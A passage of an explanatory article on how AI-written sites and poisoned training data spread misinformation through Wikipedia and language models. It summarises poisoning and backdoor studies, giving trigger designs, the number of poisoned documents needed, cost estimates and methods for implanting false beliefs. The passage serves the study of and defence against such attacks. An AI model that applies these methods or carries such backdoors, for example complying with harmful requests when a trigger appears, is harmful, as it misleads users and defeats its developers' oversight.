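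These sites are also widely read, unlike the Pravda network's propaganda sites. The audience research company Médiamétrie found that the 250 most visited reached 25% of the French population in October 2025 and nearly 40% six months later. A Wikipedia editor looking for a source on a recent event can therefore easily come across one, and many imitate the look and language of a newspaper.

Next and Wikimédia France, the association that supports Wikipedia in France, announced a joint response on 12 November 2026. It includes a moderation tool that should block new references to the listed sites. In December, volunteers are trying to remove references to 31 of the sites in 31 days. At an average of 14 references per site, that would remove about 430 of the 30,000 references, though volunteers could remove far more by choosing the most cited sites. Blocking new references matters more in the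 long run, because editors add them every day.

Propaganda sites also get into Wikipedia's footnotes. In March 2025, DFRLab and CheckFirst, a Finnish research company, counted about 1,900 links to the Pravda network on nearly 1,700 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. An editor may mistake one of the network's sites for local news when its text comes from TASS, the Russian state news agency. The count doesn't show how many articles repeated a false claim, because some of the copied reports are accurate and an article about Russian propaganda might cite the network as an example.

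If a claim in a Wikipedia article came from an AI-written site, removing or replacing only the footnote leaves the claim in place with no sign of its origin. Volunteers therefore have to check each sentence as well as its reference, as they do when a linked site has changed owners.

### From a chatbot to an article and back

False claims in AI-written text can enter the training data of later models through Wikipedia. Suppose a news site publishes a chatbot's article with a made-up claim that a flood closed a bridge in 1944. An editor adds the claim to Wikipedia and cites the article. The next Wikipedia snapshot includes the claim, a developer trains a new model on the snapshot, and the model repeats the claim to users. One of them may write another article that seems to confirm the first.

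Editors can expose most chatbot text by checking whether the cited source exists and supports the sentence, but here the source passes both checks. An editor has to ask where the news site got the flood story, and a search may turn up several other sites that copied it. People have caused similar circular sourcing without AI, as when a nonfiction book took the invented god Jar'Edo Wens from Wikipedia. Chatbots reduce the work in each step, so the same thing can happen with many more claims.

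The evidence for each link varies:

| Link | What researchers or editors have observed |
|---|---|
| Chatbots write articles for news sites | Next's list of nearly 20,000 French-language sites |
| Wikipedia editors cite those sites | More than 30,000 references |
| People paste chatbot text directly into articles | The articles that Brooks and colleagues and Wiki Education examined |
| Other people reuse that text | Students who copied AI-written sections from existing articles as a starting point |
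| AI text in Wikipedia enters training data | Almost certain for recent snapshots, but nobody has published a count |
| A model repeats a false claim it learned this way | No documented case |

Wiki Education discovered by accident that the students had copied AI-written text from Wikipedia, after Pangram flagged their practice pages. The students had planned to edit or expand the text, and without the flag they could have written a longer article based on claims that nobody had checked.

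How much of this material enters training data depends heavily on the date of the Wikipedia snapshot. The March 2023 text in Dolma 3 can contain only a little, since ChatGPT was then four months old. A dataset made from the June 2026 files would contain much more. Sentences that fail verification would be indistinguishable from the rest to a model trained on the articles' prose, because it has no access to the books cited in the footnotes.

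Misinformation reaches chatbots more directly through retrieval. Ross said at the September panel that chatbots take up new Wikipedia edits quickly, and that even obscure articles have become targets for people promoting a product or cause. AI helps them imitate Wikipedia's neutral tone, which used to take some effort. Ross did not give figures for how often these attempts succeed.

Wikipedia snapshots from before ChatGPT avoid the problem but don't cover recent events. For newer snapshots, a developer could search the article code for references to the sites on Next's list and leave out the sentences that depend on them. This would miss sites in other languages and text that someone pasted straight from a chatbot. It would also remove some true statements, but losing 30,000 sentences would matter little to a developer with trillions of words to choose from.

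## What a small share of false text does to a model

Two experiments dominate discussion of how false text in training data affects a model. In a medical experiment, false articles did harm even when they made up only 0.001% of the data. In the other, 250 documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested. Those documents taught the models to produce gibberish and made no false claims, so the result doesn't show that 250 web pages can change what a model believes, although people often read it that way.

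### False medical articles in The Pile

Alber and colleagues at NYU Langone Health published the medical experiment in Nature Medicine in January 2025. They used The Pile, a public training corpus made up of many smaller collections. Some contain expert-reviewed material, such as medical papers, and others ordinary web text that anyone could have written.

To see how much medical information depends on unchecked text, the researchers chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They found more than 14 million mentions of the 60 topics, in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents, according to TechSpot. AMPLYFI, a market intelligence company, reports that 27.4% of the material came from vulnerable collections. This figure measures exposure to unchecked text rather than the amount of false text. A hospital's web page about diabetes would count as vulnerable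 even if every word were correct. Reviewed medical papers, meanwhile, can recommend treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing false medical articles and at first used them to replace 0.5% or 1% of the information in one field. Models trained on the altered corpus produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful text about medical subjects that the false articles didn't cover.

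The researchers then kept lowering the share of false text. At 0.001%, more than 7% of the answers still contained incorrect information, TechSpot reports. TechSpot gives no rate for clean models, which also make medical mistakes, so the false articles can't account for all of the 7%. But NYU Langone Health describes the risk of medical harm as significantly greater at that level.

Clinicians judged whether the models' passages were harmful. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) note in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that the clinicians did not know which passages came from a poisoned model. This is a stronger test than asking another language model to grade them.

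The experiment has two main limits. It used a single training dataset, as Carew notes in a summary for doctors, and the researchers put the false articles straight into the corpus, so none had to get through a crawler or a filter. The researchers trained their own models on altered copies of The Pile, although NYU Langone Health names GPT-4 and Llama 2 as targets. They used Llama 2 only to estimate cost. Matching the 0.001% share in its two trillion training tokens would take 40,000 articles, which a language model could write for under $100.

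### Why medical benchmarks missed the damage

The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. A benchmark spreads its questions over the whole of medicine, so errors on one topic have little effect on the score. If 20 of 1,000 questions concern the poisoned topic and the model gets five more of them wrong, its score falls by half a percentage point. Many benchmarks are also multiple-choice, so they don't test the free-form answers a patient would read.

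Tian and Rizoiu found the same thing outside medicine. They trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter model on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and a second copy on the true versions. On 14,042 exam questions, the first copy scored 0.31 points lower than the second, a gap that could easily be chance. Both copies scored around 4 points lower than the original model. Without the second copy, the false statements would have seemed responsible for a drop that the extra training caused by itself.

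*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 paper, concludes that benchmark scores alone cannot be the main sign of safety. It recommends testing models with deliberate misinformation and comparing their answers with medical databases.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues built a check of the second kind using a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as relationships between things, for example that metformin treats type 2 diabetes. A program picks out the medical terms in a model's answer and searches the graph for the relationship the answer asserts between them. If the graph doesn't contain it, the program flags the passage. The program examines only the output, so it works with any model and doesn't require finding the false documents in the training data. It also runs on consumer hardware.

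In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, according to NYU Langone Health. AMPLYFI gives its F1 score as 85.7%. From these two figures we can work out its precision, the share of flags that were correct:

precision = (F1 × sensitivity) / (2 × sensitivity − F1) = (0.857 × 0.919) / (1.838 − 0.857) = 0.80

One flag in five was therefore a false alarm, and the share would be much higher in ordinary use, where most answers are harmless. If half the passages in the simulation were harmful, the check must have flagged about 22% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if ten of 1,000 answers were harmful, it would catch nine of them and wrongly flag more than 220 others.

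A knowledge graph also contains only what its curators have entered, so the program cannot distinguish a correct statement about a new drug from an invented one. An answer that omits an important warning may contain no relationship to flag. Medicine is unusual in having large, validated graphs, and a chatbot could not use such a database to check whether Russia had captured a particular village last week.

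### What 250 documents did

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether compromising a larger model takes more poisoned documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter at every size, so the larger models saw far more clean text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount.

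Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish when the trigger appears in a prompt. To measure this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger, and an increase of 50 meant the text was visibly broken.

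With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest, so their share of the data made little difference. The success of a second backdoor, which switched a model's output from English to German, also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true of a third, which the researchers added during later training to make a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples in that training from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the result.

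This is strong evidence about backdoors in models of these sizes. But the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, and the mix described in *Olmo 3* has about 23 times as many. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

### Why a false claim needs more than a trigger does

A trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data. Whenever the model encounters it in training, gibberish follows, and another billion clean documents do nothing to contradict that. A false claim usually has to compete with documents that say something else. As a rough guide, suppose that the pull of a false claim depends on its share of the documents that address the question:

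false share = *F* / (*F* + *T*)

*F* is the number of documents with the false version, and *T* is the number with the true version. The table shows 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 10 billion, then the same 250 after the rest of the corpus doubles. The numbers of true documents are invented.

| What the 250 documents concern | True documents | False share | False share if the corpus doubles |
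|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger phrase | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| The opening year of a local bridge | 5 | 98% | 96% |
| The capital of France | 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 0.012% |

The 250 documents make up the same negligible share of the corpus in every row. Whether the trigger works depends only on how many of them there are. For the capital of France, an attacker would need a million false documents to match the number of true ones, and twice as many if the corpus doubled. The bridge behaves almost like a trigger because few people have written about it.

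The best measurements of how the share of false text affects a model come from Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka's *Layer of Truth* (2025). They further trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 simple facts. Some texts gave the right answer, and others gave a plausible wrong one, such as that the tiger is the fastest animal.

| Share of training texts with the wrong answer | Wrong answers afterwards |
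|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55% |

The share of false text clearly matters, but the simple ratio overstates its effect, partly because the models had already learned the right answers. Churina and colleagues also found that well-known facts shifted more than specialised ones, whereas the ratio predicts that a fact with a million earlier documents behind it should be harder to shift. They tested only 52 facts, so the result may be peculiar to that selection, but it is a reason not to treat the bridge example as a general rule.

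The medical experiment suggests that a much smaller share can be enough. The 60 topics appeared in 4.5% of The Pile's documents, or 0.075% per topic on average. If false text made up 0.001% of the corpus and all of it concerned one average topic, it would be only about 1% of what the corpus contained on that topic. But most pages that mention a topic don't address the particular false claim. One of the fabricated articles described a study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. Thousands of pages discuss such operations, but few mention that they require anaesthesia. The corpus may contain almost no text contradicting an outrageous claim, because nobody has thought to deny it.

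The consistency of the false text also seems to matter. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), small models trained on contradictory data did not filter out a false rule when it was coherent, whatever their size. If this carries over to ordinary text, 50 copies of one wrong year for the bridge should do more damage than 50 different wrong years.

### Effects that survived later training

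In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues ran the first experiment to follow poisoned pretraining data through to a finished chatbot. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then trained the models to follow instructions and to prefer helpful and safe answers.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Measurable after later training |
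|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating private text from the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Favouring a product or a false comparison | No | Yes |

Only the last row concerns misinformation. The researchers chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. They planted conversations containing the answer they wanted, then tested the finished models on new wordings. The models more often gave the planted answer a higher probability than its opposite.

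That took a lot of text, since a share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, or about a million for each comparison if the researchers divided them evenly. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used held 420,000 tokens in total. Zhang and colleagues also reported that poisoning persists at 0.001%, but they tested that rate only for gibberish. In the later experiment with brand preferences in planted comments, instruction tuning removed most of the effect, so it is even less certain that planted beliefs survive.

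Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could realistically control 0.1% of a model's training data. At the time, Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the Olmo training data, so an attacker who altered 6.5% of Wikipedia would have controlled almost 0.3% of the total. In Dolma 3, Wikipedia supplies only 0.04% of the tokens, so the same attack would control less than 0.003%.

### False beliefs in larger models

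Some safety researchers deliberately give models false beliefs, for example to test how a model behaves when it doesn't know it is being evaluated. They say that a model believes a claim if it acts as though the claim were true, including on tasks that don't mention the claim.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those in the poisoning experiments, to believe false claims. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and mixed them with as many ordinary web pages. When a model was trained to believe that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, its answers about safety in commercial kitchens reflected that belief. The models usually kept plausible false beliefs even after a warning that their training had included something false, and through a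 four-turn debate with another model.

Training had a less robust effect when the claims contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified the claim as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) used 10,000 documents per fact for the same purpose in an 8-billion-parameter model. That is 40 times larger than 250, and the earlier figure is 160 times larger. Neither is a minimum, because the researchers wanted beliefs that would hold up under pressure. Models trained this way on a single false fact also became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, much as harm spread to untargeted subjects in the medical experiment.

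Far less false text can change a model's answers under the right conditions. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson over the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for various offences, but had charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. The training data included 100 short passages from the posts, which made up less than 2% of a small final batch of text. The trained model wrote about arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

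So 250 pages may well change a model's answers about an obscure subject, especially if they come late in training. None of these experiments shows that 250 pages scattered through a full-sized pretraining corpus can change a model's answers about a subject that thousands of reliable pages cover.

### Whether later training and retrieval correct the errors

There are good reasons to think large commercial models correct most errors of this kind. Their developers train them extensively after pretraining, and the backdoor that made a model switch languages slowly weakened as Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text. A system that searches the web can also find a better source than the one it learned from, at least on a well-covered subject.

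Models may learn to recognise unreliable pages. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) found that two events mentioned in the same news article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. If one statement on a page is false, a model can therefore predict the rest better by expecting more falsehoods. However, the finding is little evidence about misinformation itself, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, and an honest report that something did not happen also produces a "false" label.

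Models trained on false text can be hard to correct. In the medical experiment, neither changes to the prompt nor instruction tuning repaired the poisoned models. Tian and Rizoiu found that continuing to train without the false statements didn't help either. After 2,048 further training steps, the number of prompts that produced the false capital had risen from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the true capitals restored the direct answers, but not always the model's ability to use them. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game in which the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is among four listed cities. A fixed program then uses the answers to pick one of eight cities. After correction, the poisoned models preferred the right capital at least 96% of the time when asked directly, but the program picked the right city in 10.8% of games, slightly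 below chance. With models that had never seen the false statements, it picked the right city in 88.4% of games.

That result comes from the harshest version of the experiment, in which false statements replaced the true ones. When the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, as they would in a web corpus, the corrected models still led to the right city in 82.7% of games.

Retrieval is also vulnerable to false text because models tend to accept the text they are given. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports on a February 2026 study that tested nine leading models with more than a million prompts. The models could repeat false medical claims as true when the claims appeared in realistic hospital notes or social media discussions. *HealthContradict* (2026) notes that medical retrieval systems select documents mostly for relevance, although relevant sources can contradict one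 another.

Retrieval also helps least in data voids, where few pages cover a topic and training is most vulnerable to false text, because a web search will probably find the same pages that misled the model. For systems that look things up, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* considers manipulated text that the system reads during use to be often a more pressing problem than poisoned training data.
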